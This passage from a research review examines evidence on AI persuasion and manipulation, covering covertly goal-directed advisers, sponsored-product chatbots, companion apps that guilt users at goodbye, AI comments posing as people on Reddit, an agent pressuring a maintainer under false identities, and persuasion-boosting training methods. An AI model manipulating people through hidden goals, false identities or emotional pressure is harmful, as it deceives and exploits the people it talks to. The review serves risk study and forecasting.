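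Indian participants differed from British and American participants in 22 of 24 statistical comparisons. They were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them became more firmly convinced. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate to a political cause. However, Akbulut and colleagues pooled people from different conditions, so these comparisons don't show how much AI's advantage over the cards varied by country. Indian participants may simply have been more willing to sign and give, with or without the AI. The results are a good reason not to apply British or American figures to the rest of the world, but they don't provide a corrected figure.

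### Advice that leaves people worse off

In the DeepMind study, neither fund was clearly the wrong choice, nor was any of the supplements. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller trial, tested whether AI can push people towards options designed to be bad for them. The researchers gave 233 people imaginary problems about either spending money or handling an emotional conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for the conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers randomly assigned them to a neutral adviser meant to help, an adviser with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or an adviser with the same hidden aim and a list of established psychological strategies.

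In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative adviser. With the neutral adviser, the figure was 35.8% according to the paper's abstract and 28.3% according to its results section. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 41.5% with the manipulative advisers and 12.8% with the neutral one. Most people found the manipulative advisers helpful, although 29% of those who received financial advice from the one with the list of strategies mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

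These differences are large, but the comparison exaggerates what manipulation did by itself. The neutral adviser helped people find the good option, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Oddly, at least 28% of financial decisions got worse even with a helpful adviser. The harmful options may not have looked very harmful, so people may have had little reason to resist them. Each group had only about 39 people, and nobody stood to lose anything. The researchers also excluded people whose health made them vulnerable to distress, whom a real manipulator might look for.

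Choices in an online shop are closer to ordinary life. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers pick a book that they expected to receive. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so random choices would have produced a sponsored pick about 20% of the time. In January 2026, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,200 people to a search engine that listed sponsored books first, a chatbot that showed them first but described every book neutrally, or a chatbot told to persuade people to choose them. A sponsored book was the choice of 22.4% of people using the search engine, 26.8% of those using the neutral chatbot and 61.2% of those using the persuasive one.

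The difference between the two chatbots is strong evidence that the persuasion did the work, because they used the same screen and the same catalogue. Few people realised what was happening. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot said that they had noticed any steering. In February, the researchers added a warning and a "Sponsored" label for a new group, and 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. The drop from 61.2% was not statistically significant. (The two groups took part a few weeks apart, so this comparison is a little weaker than one within the same experiment.)

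People were probably easy to sway because they didn't care much which book they got. After choosing, they could take a dollar instead, and between 61% and 70% of each group did, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Salvi and colleagues point out that people who had been steered kept their book about as often as everyone else, and take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. It could also be that most people found one book about as good as another and the chatbot settled a near-tie. Either effect would be useful to a seller, but the result is little evidence that a chatbot could get someone to change their bank or empty a savings account.

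### Do manipulative techniques add anything?

A model that manipulates more often does not necessarily influence people more. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of replies with a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but the share of opponents who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which is well within sampling noise. Across all three subjects and four outcomes, the instruction made a significant difference in only three of twelve comparisons.

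Two of those three were in health, where the model with only a hidden goal had done rather badly. Participants in health also rated the model as more knowledgeable and more helpful when it was instructed to manipulate. The instructions may have made a stilted model livelier rather than made manipulation work. Counting cues could have helped settle this, but the researchers had checked their counting method only on policy conversations and didn't apply it to finance or health.

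People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of tests they ran. The model may also have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

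The cue rates are fairly rough. The AI model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its labels matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. Experts who reviewed a few of these difficult cases agreed with the AI judge only slightly more often than chance, and with laypeople even less. The instruction almost certainly made Gemini more manipulative, since the rate more than tripled. But if a later model scored 25% or 35% with a different judge, that score alone would be very weak evidence about whether models were changing.

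In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the list of psychological strategies also did not increase the share of people who moved to a harmful option, in either kind of problem. In the bookshop, telling the chatbot to hide its intentions reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. Fewer people noticed the steering as well, so a manipulator who needs to stay hidden may have to accept a smaller effect.

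Giving a model a covert goal seems to account for most of the effect in these experiments, and instructions on how to manipulate added little. That would make manipulation easier for someone with no knowledge of psychology. The models with only a hidden goal may still have persuaded people unfairly. In the bookshop, the chatbots rarely made things up, but the behaviour most closely associated with success was discouraging people from the other books, by adding caveats or describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. A one-sided account like this can misrepresent the choice, which counts as manipulation under the definition used here, but it isn't among the eight cues in the DeepMind study. Its absence from the list may partly explain why propensity fails to predict efficacy.

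### Emotional pressure from companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or romantic partner, and its maker usually earns more when people keep talking to it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. It examined five popular apps and found many "dark patterns", design features that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make.

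The best evidence on emotional pressure comes from how AI companion apps reply when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six widely used apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on mental health and belongs to a company with a legal commitment to public benefit.

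OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the users' side of each conversation, and the farewells came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". Chatbots may manipulate simulated users more than real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's replies with a manipulative cue more than doubled, to 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only the hidden goal. The 37.4% figure shouldn't be taken as the rate that real users encounter, though the companion apps might behave differently from Gemini.

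De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work on real people. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes in May 2025 and then send it a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. After the polite goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. After a hint that the chatbot had something more to say, they stayed for 98 seconds, and the other manipulative replies kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds. All five differences were statistically significant.

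Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people who received manipulative replies sent more messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and 75% of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. The immediate gain was at most about a minute and a half of extra use, so an app could easily lose more than it gains this way.

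An extra minute and a half of conversation is also a much smaller effect than control over someone's life. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with the games, and a follow-up four weeks later found the games more habit-forming. However, the trial wasn't designed to test a companion that tries to exploit its user. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may be much easier to influence than a volunteer who has used one for three weeks, but there is hardly any evidence on this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the harms as plausible risks and calls for longer studies to separate the chatbot's effects from problems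 its users already had.

### The covert test on Reddit

All of these participants knew they were in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion in people who didn't know. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-written comments to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The poster can award a mark called a delta to a comment that changes their view, even partly.

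*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the researchers' extended abstract, reports that the AI comments earned a delta 17% of the time when the models saw only the post, and 18% of the time when they also received a guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. Human comments earned one 3% of the time. The personalised version ranked in the 99th percentile of regular commenters and in the 98th among "experts", who had already earned many deltas.

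The researchers ran the experiment without the consent of the forum's members or moderators. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as people, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, and that Reddit made formal legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

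The 99th percentile is weak evidence of exceptional persuasive ability. The researchers didn't randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters. They had the models write 16 drafts for each post and used another model to choose the best, while the human figure includes hasty comments. They also excluded the 583 of 1,061 posts that had since been deleted. If people who dislike being challenged are more likely to delete their posts, the remaining 478 came from unusually persuadable people. Everyone who posts on this forum has also asked to be argued with, so their reactions are a poor guide to the general public's.

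The test is even weaker evidence about manipulation in particular. The comments may have won deltas because the false identities gave them unearned authority, or because the arguments were enough on their own. The researchers didn't compare comments with and without invented identities, so we can't tell which from their figures. The comparison between personalised and unpersonalised comments is more trustworthy because they randomised it, and the difference was about one percentage point.

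In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent (a system that can act online by itself) had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

### Why there is no growth rate to extrapolate

A forecaster needs at least two measurements made in the same way at different times, and preferably several. For manipulation there appear to be only single measurements. In the financial problems set by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative adviser moved 27 to 33 percentage points more decisions to a harmful option than the neutral, helpful adviser did, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. About a year later, the share of people who changed sides in finance was 30 points higher with the manipulative version of Gemini than with the one-sided cards. These similar figures can't show whether AI became much better at manipulation in that year or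 didn't improve at all, because the two studies used different comparisons and counted different outcomes.

Comparing several models within one study doesn't solve the problem either. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers. All five were recent, so the result doesn't show how older models would have done. With about 80 people per model in each group, the study could also detect a difference between two models only if it was roughly 15 points or more.

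The DeepMind experiments would be the easiest to repeat with each new model. The company first published results from them alongside Gemini 3 Pro, in its safety framework reporting, and the researchers have made their materials public. If they repeated the finance experiment with the same cards, instructions and type of participant, the odds ratios would be comparable across models. But with about 500 people in each group, the share who changed sides would have to rise by about 6 points between two models to be statistically distinguishable from no change. A real improvement of 2 points per model would probably go undetected until the third or fourth repeat.

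A chatbot's propensity to manipulate would be hard to extrapolate even with better data, because a developer can change it from one version to the next. Flourish gave manipulative replies to 0% of farewells and PolyBuzz to 59%, though both were on the market at the same time. Forecasting how often chatbots will manipulate people in 2030 therefore largely means predicting what companies will choose to do and what regulators will allow.

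A forecaster can safely say that by early 2026 AI systems could steer low-stakes choices without most people noticing. Nobody knows how fast this ability is growing. The trend in open argument is the obvious substitute, and the experiments give it some support, since a model with a hidden goal and no special instructions did nearly as well as one told to manipulate. But ethics rules limited how aggressive the models could be, and no experiment has measured whether skill at manipulation improves at the same rate as skill at argument. A forecast based on the trend in argument is therefore a good deal more uncertain than that trend's confidence interval shows.

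## How far can the trend in persuasiveness be extrapolated?

Researchers have measured how persuasive language models of very different sizes are in open argument. If the computing power behind the largest models keeps growing at its recent rate, the trend in these results implies a gain of about one percentage point a year in persuasive effect. This is slow compared with the 3.5 points that GPT-4o apparently gained between August 2024 and March 2025 from a change in OpenAI's post-training. The extrapolation is a fair estimate of what larger models would add by themselves, but it is a poor estimate of how persuasive AI will be in a given year because it leaves out such changes.

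### Single messages

An early study of model size gave little reason to expect further gains from larger models. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, and showed them to 25,982 people in a randomised experiment. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), the models ranged from about 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to leading systems such as GPT-4. Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns diminished sharply, and the leading models barely outperformed models a tenth of their size or smaller.

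Larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they more often completed the task, meaning that they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once a model can reliably write a sensible paragraph about immigration, making it larger brings no further improvement in this respect. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that further increases in model size would do little to make single messages more persuasive.

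Conversation differs from a single message because the model has to answer objections it couldn't foresee and keep finding new things to say. In the 2025 experiments with British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. The researchers suggest that larger models may also increase persuasiveness more in conversation than in single messages, which is a good reason to base a forecast on the conversation results instead of the earlier ones.

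### Fitting a line to seventeen models

To measure the trend, the researchers estimated a persuasive effect for each of 17 models, excluding versions they had trained specifically to persuade. They plotted these effects against the amount of computing power each model's developer used for pre-training, the initial large-scale phase of training.

Anyone can estimate how much computation went into training an open model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6 × (0.5 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. The largest open model in the study, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 5,000 times as many.

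A range this wide would be unreadable on an ordinary axis, so the researchers used the logarithm, on which each step to the right multiplies computing power by ten. They then fitted a straight line, giving more weight to the models whose effects they had measured more precisely:

persuasive effect = 1.39 + 1.59 × log₁₀(*C*)

Here *C* is the amount of computation in units of 10²¹ operations, and the constant 1.39 applies to the first of the three experiments. For Llama 3.1 405B, log₁₀(*C*) is 4.56 and the line gives an effect of 8.6 points, close to the measured 8.7. For Qwen1.5-0.5B it gives 2.8 points, more than twice the measured 1.2.

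A straight line on this kind of graph means diminishing returns, because each further 1.59 points takes ten times as much computing power as the last. The "log scaling law" of 2024 and the straight line of 2025 therefore describe the same general shape. On this account, persuasiveness rises steadily from year to year only because computing power has been growing exponentially.

The slope depends on which models one includes. Across all 17 it is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing power (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Ten of them were open models to which the researchers had given identical post-training, using 100,000 conversations that had nothing to do with persuasion, and for these the slope is 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25). The other seven had their developers' own post-training, and their slope is 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85), so these seven alone don't show that more computing power helps at all.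 (The article that *Science* published in December 2025 gives the same three slopes as the preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues had released in July.)

The ten open models give the cleanest estimate of what extra pre-training adds, but only when post-training stays the same. Among the developers' own models, post-training also varies, and it can easily outweigh size. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B in two forms. Its effect was 6.3 points with their own basic post-training and 8.7 with Alibaba's, which matched Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 28 times the computing power but only the basic post-training. If developers' post-training helps middling models this much, it will flatten the trend line. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 had an effect of 8.5 points, and xAI's Grok-3, with an estimated 180 times the computing power, reached only 9.1 in a later experiment.

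The slope of 0.32 is also very imprecise, because it is based on only seven models. The developers of five of them haven't published how much computing power they used, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied an estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders had said. The interval around 0.32 contains both of the other slopes. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the developers' models directly with the ten open ones, the slopes differed by 1.39 points, with an interval (0.11 to 2.72) that only just excludes zero.

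The line may also not stay straight at the top. Among the ten open models, the effect rises by about 2.7 points per tenfold increase across the five smallest and by about 1.6 across the five largest. The researchers tested for a bend by leaving out each model in turn and predicting its effect from the rest, once with a straight line and once with a flexible curve. For the open models, the curve predicted slightly better, but the improvement was less than twice its standard error, so they kept the straight line. For all 17 models together, the two did about equally well. Ten models are too few to settle whether the line bends, which matters a good deal because forecasters extend it from its upper end.

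### From a slope to a date

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI. On the logarithmic axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, a factor of five is log₁₀(5), or 0.70 of a step. At the overall slope of 1.59 points per step, persuasiveness would rise by 0.70 × 1.59, or about 1.1 points a year. A gain of 5 points, slightly more than AI's lead over champion debaters in the 2026 experiments, would take 5 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.5 years. The other slopes give quite different answers.

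| Models used for the slope | Gain per year (pp, with 95% interval) | Years to gain 5 pp |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.1 (0.75 to 1.5) | 4.5 (3.4 to 6.7) |
| 10 with identical post-training | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 3.9 (3.2 to 5.0) |
| 7 with developers' own post-training | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.3) | 22 (3.9 to never) |

The last experiment ended in May 2025, when the leading models had an average effect of about 10.6 points. If the overall slope continued from there, the effect would reach 15.6 points in late 2029, with an interval from late 2028 to early 2032. By the end of 2028, it would have risen by about 4 points (2.7 to 5.4).

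These intervals cover only the uncertainty in the slope. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six for the yearly growth factor in computing power, which would change the central estimate of 4.5 years to 5.2 or 4.0. A more serious uncertainty is whether computing power can keep growing at this rate for long enough. Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, so a leading training run would cost nearly 300 times as much after 4.5 years. Five more points require about 1,400 times the computing power, which extends the line more than three tenfold steps beyond the largest model tested, while the whole measured range covers fewer than five.

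Epoch AI thinks the trends will probably continue through 2030. Its earlier analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, recommended a baseline of compute growing by a factor of four to five a year, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues are less sure that investment can sustain this growth, and add that there may be limits to how far anyone can persuade people. The extrapolation becomes hard to take seriously in the medium term, because the gain of nearly 12 points it gives by the end of 2035 would require about 25 million times the computing power of 2025.

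Larger models were also not the main source of progress in the period the experiments covered. OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-4o less than eight months apart, and the 3.5 points between them would take just over three years to gain at the rate the line gives. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be considerably larger. (Its accuracy suffered, with the share of its claims that were accurate falling by 12.5 points.)

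Extrapolating from this jump, which would give more than 5 points a year, would also be a mistake, because it is the largest gain between two versions of a model in these experiments. Grok-3 was newer and much larger than the August version of GPT-4o but only 0.4 points more persuasive. OpenAI does not publish its post-training methods, so outsiders can't tell what caused the jump or whether another like it is still to come. Post-training seems to produce gains in jumps of unpredictable size, and two or three observed jumps are too few to establish a rate.

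### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI presumably made its changes for general reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed purely at persuasion, with two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on examples to imitate. When the researchers did this with about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, the persuasive effect rose by 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

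The method that worked used a reward model, a second AI system that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant received the highest-scoring one. Across two open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3.

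The smaller of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, can run on a laptop. Its effect rose by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. That put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose pre-training took an estimated 50 times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems without the safeguards that large developers put on their models.

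That may be right, but a version of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies, so the whole system would not have run on a laptop. It also depended on tens of thousands of conversations in which the researchers had measured how far each person's opinion moved, and most people would find such data expensive to collect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) are withholding most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their outcomes to train a persuasion model. A large fraud ring might not need those transcripts, because it already has a record of which conversations ended in a payment.

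Reward models increased persuasiveness much less in systems that already had their developers' post-training. The average gain was 0.6 points, with none in the second experiment and 0.8 in the third. A possible reason is that these systems write more consistent replies, so the reward model has little to choose between. If so, the method will matter most to people using weaker open models, and it may narrow the gap between them and the leading developers without making the most persuasive systems much more so. However, the researchers chose only among replies written with the same persuasion strategy, and choosing across strategies might well have produced larger gains.

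### Personalisation

Many people expect AI to become much more persuasive by tailoring its arguments to each person. The 2025 experiments tested three ways of doing this. In the simplest, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it. In the other two, they combined this information with age, gender, party and six other details, and used it to fine-tune the model in one case and to train the reward model in the other.

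Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the methods added more than one point. In the Reddit experiment, the difference between personalised and unpersonalised comments was similarly small. Personalisation can only help to the extent that different people respond to different arguments, and these results suggest that most people respond to much the same arguments on political issues.

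The 0.43-point result is precise, but it concerns a limited kind of personalisation, based on details such as a person's age, party and opinion on one policy. An assistant that had read someone's messages for two years would know whom they trust and what they fear, and the experiments did not test anything like this. The result is therefore a reason not to forecast a large gain in persuasiveness from demographic targeting, but it is much weaker evidence about systems with long memories.

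### The best combination tested

A determined operator would use the best model, strategy and training together. To estimate how persuasive that would be, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the persuasiveness of each combination, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They predicted each conversation's effect without using its own result, so the selection did not simply favor lucky outcomes. They then measured how much these 500 conversations had actually changed people's views.

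The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The AI also made far more claims in these conversations, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The trend line puts leading models at 15.6 points in late 2029, but someone who combined the best methods of spring 2025 could already do slightly better. The two figures measure different things, since 15.6 is for a typical leading model using a mixture of strategies, some of which work badly. That difference matters because a manipulator has no reason to use the strategies that work badly. A forecast of when models will reach a given level of persuasion can be wrong by more than four years in either direction if it doesn't specify how hard the operator is trying.

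The operator's advantage may shrink. If developers' ordinary post-training comes to include whatever makes the best combinations work, the average model's persuasiveness will rise faster than the maximum. The weak results of reward models on developers' systems suggest that some of this had already happened by 2025.

### Have later models followed the line?

A simple check is to compare the 11.8 points for the March 2025 GPT-4o with the 13.9 points that AI averaged in the first two experiments of the 2026 expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A rise of 2.1 points in about half a year would be much faster than the line implies.

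But the two figures come from different experiments, and the difference in instructions alone could account for the rise. In 2025, each conversation used one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random, and the 11.8 points are the average across all eight. Some strategies, such as drawing out the person's views before arguing, made models less persuasive than having no particular strategy. In the expert study, every AI used the most successful of the eight, relying on facts and evidence. In the last of the 2025 experiments, people whose AI used that strategy ended about 3.0 points higher than the average across all eight. Adding 3.0 to 11.8 gives 14.8 points for the old GPT-4o, higher than the 13.9 for the AI systems in the expert study. The true figure may be higher still, because the old GPT-4o benefited more than the August version from being told to use facts.

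This calculation doesn't show that AI became less persuasive, because other things changed too, including the topics and the control group's task. Conversations in the expert study were also longer, typically 14 minutes compared with 9. The 13.9 figure is an average over several models, including ChatGPT-4o itself. Some of these differences probably raised the measured effect and others lowered it, and the published averages aren't enough to work out the net result.

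Even within the expert study, the estimate of AI's effect depends on which experiments are included. It is 13.9 points over the first two experiments but about 12.9 over the first three. The third took place roughly five months after the others, so the effect seems, if anything, to have been smaller in the later experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the experiments, so this is not evidence of a decline. It does show that the estimate can easily shift by a point, about as much as the trend line rises in a year, for reasons unrelated to progress in AI.

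Comparisons between models within the expert study avoid most of these problems because all the models received the same instructions and proposals. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, so they chose it for the donation experiment. The newer version of Claude doing best is consistent with persuasiveness still rising. But a ranking doesn't show how fast persuasiveness is rising, and not every model took part in every experiment. It is also impossible to place these models on the 2025 line without knowing how much computing power their developers used.

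The 2025 experiments show how to test the trend properly. All three tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using the same design except that the number of political issues rose from ten to about 700. The model's effect was almost the same each time, at 8.4, 8.5 and 8.6 points. If researchers repeated that design with an old model and several new ones side by side, they could trust the difference between them. With samples as large as in the third experiment, the standard error of such a difference would be about 0.4 points, small enough to detect a gain of 1.1. They would need to use exactly the same version of the old model, because "GPT-4o" can refer to systems whose effects differ by 3.5 points.

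### Why pre-training is a poor yardstick

Even with better experiments, the trend would be hard to extrapolate, because pre-training explains less and less of the difference between new models and old ones.

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers strengthen this ability mainly in post-training. Since these models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines the results of many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Two models with identical pre-training can now differ greatly in ability, yet they would sit at the same place on the horizontal axis. None of OpenAI's reasoning models was among the 17 models used to fit the line, so it provides almost no evidence on whether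 reasoning makes a model more persuasive.

The worked forecast also applies a slope for pre-training computing power to Epoch's figure of fivefold annual growth, which covers all of training. If developers are moving a larger share of their computing power into the later stages, the computing power used in pre-training must be growing less than fivefold a year, and the forecast of 1.1 points a year overstates the gain from pre-training. But the later stages may add persuasiveness that the trend line leaves out, which would make the forecast too low. There's no reason to think that these two errors cancel out.

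xAI's models show how little the axis may capture. The largest training run of known size, according to Epoch AI, is the one for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate for Grok-3 in the 2025 study was 4.6 × 10²⁶. On the line, that difference is worth about 0.05 points, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected the two models to be equally persuasive, whatever xAI had changed in between.

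Operators can also use computing power to run a model rather than to train one. Generating 12 replies and sending the best one made a small model as persuasive as a large one, though it takes at least 12 times as much computation per message. An operator can do this with an existing model, so persuasiveness could rise without any change on the horizontal axis.

Persuasiveness could instead be plotted against general ability, as measured by an index like Epoch's, or against release date. Both would reflect the effects of post-training. But much of the recent progress in general ability has been in areas such as mathematics and programming, and it isn't obvious that this progress makes models more persuasive. With single messages, increasing model size added little persuasiveness once models could do the task properly. In conversation, persuasiveness seems to depend on how many relevant claims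 a model can supply, and the models of 2025 could already supply far more than people. Persuasiveness could therefore level off while general ability keeps rising, or a new kind of post-training could raise persuasiveness by several points within a few months, as happened with GPT-4o.

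## What has been forecast, and how have the forecasts turned out?

Very few people have published a forecast about AI persuasion that events could prove wrong. Sam Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion is the best known, but it has no date. The best-documented forecasts were about whether OpenAI would report a "High" persuasion score by the end of 2025. Nobody could judge them right or wrong, because OpenAI stopped scoring persuasion in April of that year. As a result, we have almost no evidence of how well anyone can predict AI's ability to persuade.

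### Altman's prediction

In a post on 25 October 2023, Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence, which he said "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post in full. The prediction is easier to confirm than to refute, because refuting it would require general intelligence to become superhuman first or at about the same time, and that could take many years.

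There was a decent case for expecting AI to surpass people at mathematics long before persuasion. Persuading others has helped humans survive and reproduce for a very long time, so evolution may have made us good at persuasion but not at algebra.

Whether Altman's prediction has come true depends on what counts as "superhuman". AI had matched ordinary people at persuasion by late 2024, but that is hardly superhuman. Surpassing experts in text is a better threshold, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI had done so by the first half of 2026, when few people would have said that AI was superhuman across the board. By that standard, the prediction came true. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, covered the results under the heading "Superpersuasion". But AI's lead over experts depended on writing faster and at greater length, so someone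 who takes "superhuman" to mean choosing words better could reasonably say that the prediction hasn't come true yet.

Less than eight weeks after Altman's post, his company, OpenAI, set a much stricter standard. Its first plan for managing catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), used the phrase "superhuman persuasive threat" for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* treated Altman's post as a preview of this part of the plan. No experiment has shown persuasive ability close to that, so by OpenAI's standard the prediction is still open.

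The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) uses a looser standard and argues that the events of 2025 proved Altman right. Its evidence is mostly about people who became attached to chatbots or whose delusions a chatbot encouraged. One was a cognitively impaired man of 76 who set out to meet a chatbot persona at an address it had invented, fell on the way and later died. Such cases show that chatbots can influence what vulnerable people do, but not that the influence was superhuman, since a human swindler might have lured the same man out of his house just as easily.

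Altman has since described a different worry, that a model might subtly convince the whole world of something without anyone intending it. He raised it with the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman again gave no date, and this claim would be even harder to test. If nearly everyone talks to the same model, there is no control group to show what people would have believed otherwise.

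### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's framework at least defined risk levels that a forecaster could make predictions about. OpenAI used it to rate its models from Low to Critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. For persuasion, the first three levels depended on what sort of human persuasion a model could replace at almost no cost.

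| Level | What the model can do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | It resembles hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would help scammers and campaigns |
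| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

Each model received one score before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and one after. OpenAI planned to base the pre-mitigation score on tests of versions specially trained for the misuse in question, to see the worst case. It promised to release a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or lower, and to continue developing it only if that score was High or lower.

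OpenAI's Medium level corresponds roughly to persuading as well as an ordinary person, and Critical to persuading far better than any human. High was its version of a severe-harm threshold. No level corresponds to persuading as well as an expert does in text, so the step from Medium to High is very large. A model could beat champion debaters, and so be clearly more persuasive than a random person, without being as persuasive as someone who changes a country's politics.

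It is also hard to say what such an equal would look like, because the framework's definition doesn't name anyone who would count as a country-wide change agent. The obvious candidates are famous politicians and preachers, who had organisations, loyal followers and often lucky timing as well as skill with words. An experiment in which one person talks to one chatbot can't measure most of these advantages. OpenAI acknowledged that its levels were "speculative" and said it would refine them as research progressed.

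### The tests on Reddit arguments

OpenAI's main published evidence on persuasion came from r/ChangeMyView, the same forum that the Zurich researchers used for their covert experiment. OpenAI collected replies that people had written there, had its models write their own, and asked human evaluators how persuasive the replies were. It did not post anything on the forum. A model's score was the probability that evaluators would rate its reply as more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI presented this figure as a rough percentile.

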